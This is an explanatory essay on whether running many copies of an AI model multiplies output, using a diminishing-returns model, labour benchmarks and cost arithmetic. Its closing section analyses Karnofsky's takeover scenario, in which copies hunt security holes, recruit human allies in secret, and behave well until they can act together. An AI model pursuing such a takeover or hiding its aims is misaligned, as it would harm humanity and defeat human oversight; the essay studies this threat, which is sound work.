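In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system in many very general domains (reproduced in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*). Because the definition is based on performance rather than size, 300 million copies would meet it only if they achieved far more together than existing companies and scientific communities do.

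### One plan or many

Comparing a workforce of copies with Google's staff suggests that 1,000 times as many workers could achieve 1,000 times as much. This relies on the unstated assumption that ordinary human plans succeed in proportion to the labour put into them, which is nearly true of some plans but badly wrong for others.

Suppose that *n* copies working on one task count as *n*^λ workers. If they split into *m* equal teams with different tasks, their total output is

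*m* × (*n*/*m*)^λ.

With a million copies and λ = 0.5, the way they divide makes an enormous difference:

| Arrangement | Output as a multiple of one copy's |
|---|---|
| One team of 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 teams of 1,000 | about 32,000 |
| 1,000,000 copies working separately | 1,000,000 |

A million copies cannot always work separately, because some projects, such as developing a new cancer drug, need many workers to coordinate. Working separately also requires a million different jobs that somebody will pay for.

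### Jobs that copies can repeat

Freelance work and customer support come closest to the last row of the table, because copies can do each job separately. The first limit is whether a copy can do the job at all.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, measured this with 240 real projects in fields including architecture, video, product design and data analysis, mostly from freelancers on the job platform Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and $633. Human judges compared the AI's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

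When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. In November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The number of projects within reach therefore grew 16-fold in 13 months because of better models and the software and budgets they worked with. Adding copies could not have produced this growth, because copies of one model tend to succeed and fail at the same kinds of work. A million copies of Fable 5.2 would mostly compete for the same two fifths of the projects.

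Several copies could attempt each project, but someone would have to identify the good attempts. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human verdicts on older models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges had passed 6.3%. In the original study by Mazeika and colleagues, human judges averaged 11.4 minutes per project. At that rate, checking a million projects would take 190,000 hours, or a year's work for about 95 people.

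Failed attempts also cost money. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt cost that much and 41.3% succeeded, clients would have to pay at least $363 per completed project for the work to break even, which is well above the median price and well below the average. The $363 figure is a rough guide, because many attempts cost less than the limit and Fable 5.2 may need a different budget. Copies might do best by choosing larger projects, since the models succeeded at least as often on work that took people longer.

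Even when every copy does acceptable work, income can grow more slowly than output, or not at all. Suppose customers buy four times as many logos when the price halves. Quadrupling sales then only doubles income, as if λ were 0.5, even though the copies haven't interfered with each other's work. If customers buy only twice as many at half the price, income doesn't grow.

Customers keep much of the benefit in that case. Mazeika and colleagues measure a related effect, autoflation, which is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing all the projects when each is done in the cheapest acceptable way. Suppose three projects cost $200, $500 and $1,300, and AI can do only the first, for $10. The total falls from $2,000 to $1,810, so autoflation is 9.5%. If competition passes that saving on to customers, the owner of the copies earns little of it.

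The index also leaves out many kinds of remote work, including projects that require client contact or teamwork. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are self-contained and lean towards multimedia, so a high score would not mean that AI can do whole jobs.

Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own staff's work support that caution. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

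### One business or a thousand businesses

A single company has to find customers, earn their trust and respond to what they want, and these steps are much harder to repeat than a freelance job. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to prepare the first issues, and gave the business a 20–40% chance of success.

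Mollick stopped the experiment before the business opened, so nobody knows whether the model could have run it. He thought he could make a real attempt with a few hours of human work a week.

A thousand copies could read the agendas much faster than one, but the business would not earn 1,000 times as much. The number of equipment sellers is limited, and they need time to decide whether the service is worth paying for. The limits on joint work also apply in full to a political campaign, which has a fixed number of voters and an election date, and to an invention, which needs a series of trials, each depending on the last.

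The copies could instead start 1,000 separate businesses. If each had a 30% chance of earning $20,000 a year, they would earn $6 million a year in total, on average. But copies with the same instructions tend to choose the same ideas, and 1,000 services for equipment sellers would mostly take each other's customers. Even different businesses could fail together if the copies all made the same mistake, such as overestimating how many people answer sales emails from an AI.

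Human attention would limit the number of businesses too. If each one needed three hours of human work a week, 1,000 businesses would need 75 full-time employees. That is a small staff for so many businesses, but it would grow in proportion to their number.

### How many copies are worth running?

A company does not need every copy to be as productive as the first. It only needs the next copy to earn more than it costs. Suppose that one copy's output is worth *V* a day, that *n* copies produce *V* × *n*^λ, and that each copy costs *c* a day. The company's profit is

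*V* × *n*^λ − *c* × *n*.

One more copy adds about λ*V* × *n*^(λ − 1) to the value of the output. If λ is below 1, this amount shrinks as the team grows. Profit is highest when it has fallen to *c*, which happens at

*n* = (λ*V*/*c*)^(1/(1 − λ)).

Suppose *V* is $1,000, *c* is $50 and λ is 0.5. The best number of copies is 100, which together produce $10,000 worth of output a day and cost $5,000. If the cost of a copy falls to $5, the best number rises to 10,000. Output is then worth $100,000, so a tenfold fall in cost leads to 100 times as many copies and ten times as much output. The average copy now contributes only $10 a day, 1% of what one copy produces alone, but that is still twice its cost.

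The effect of cheaper copies depends strongly on λ:

| λ | Increase in copies after a tenfold fall in cost | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 2,150 times | 215 times |

Costs have fallen by even more than this. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. At λ = 0.5, a company would respond by running 169 times as many copies after a year and would get 13 times as much output. Someone who looked only at the number of copies would greatly overestimate the growth in the company's output.

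One company can expand this quickly, but all companies together may not find enough chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), but demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). A shortage would keep *c* high and the best number of copies low.

Buying faster copies can also be better than buying more copies. Anthropic offers a mode in which Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. At full speed, a copy in this mode uses 2.5 times as many tokens per hour and so costs five times as much. The same money would buy five ordinary copies, which count as 5^λ workers. Five ordinary copies get more done than one fast copy only if λ is above about 0.57, assuming the copies don't have to wait for tools or people.

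For some work, the best number of copies is zero. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. But if λ is 1 and a copy earns more than it costs, the formula sets no limit on the number of copies. Repeatable jobs come close to this case, so the number of copies doing them depends on how soon customers run out or prices fall.

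### When the aim is power

Karnofsky's takeover scenario combines plans that gain very different amounts from extra copies. Copies could search thousands of computer systems for security holes at the same time, and a single serious hole might be enough. They could make money by trading, but when one copy buys an underpriced share, the opportunity shrinks for the others. Developing an advanced weapon would require copies to work together through a sequence of steps.

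Extra copies could harm a plan that depends on secrecy. If the copies try to recruit human allies and each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts. Karnofsky expects the copies would mostly behave well until they could act together, and that people might notice warning signs without reacting in time.

But a takeover would only need a certain amount of useful effort, which a very large workforce might supply even with steep diminishing returns. Suppose a plan needs as much effort as 10,000 people could provide if they lost nothing to coordination. With λ = 0.5, it would take 100 million copies, which is within Karnofsky's estimate for a single developer. With λ = 0.4, it would take 10 billion. No one knows λ well enough to tell these cases apart.

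The people resisting a takeover would have coordination costs too. If 300 million copies faced 5 billion equally capable people, and λ were 0.5 for both sides, the copies would have about 24% as much useful effort as the people, rather than the 6% they would have if returns were proportional. If the copies outnumbered the people ten to one, their advantage would be only about threefold. Diminishing returns therefore help whichever side is smaller, which at first could be the AI.

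The same is true of competition between developers, who can all run copies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google and Meta owned about a third. Suppose two developers compete for one prize, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its useful effort. A developer with four times as many copies as its rival wins 80% of the time if λ is 1, but only 67% if λ is 0.5. If both then run ten times as many copies, their chances stay the same but their costs rise.

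Karnofsky doubts that this balance of power would protect people. He argues that if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate with one another, their total numbers and resources relative to humanity's would matter, not how many companies owned them. But models from rival developers have different weights and training, so even if copies of one model were perfectly loyal to each other, they might not cooperate with copies of another.
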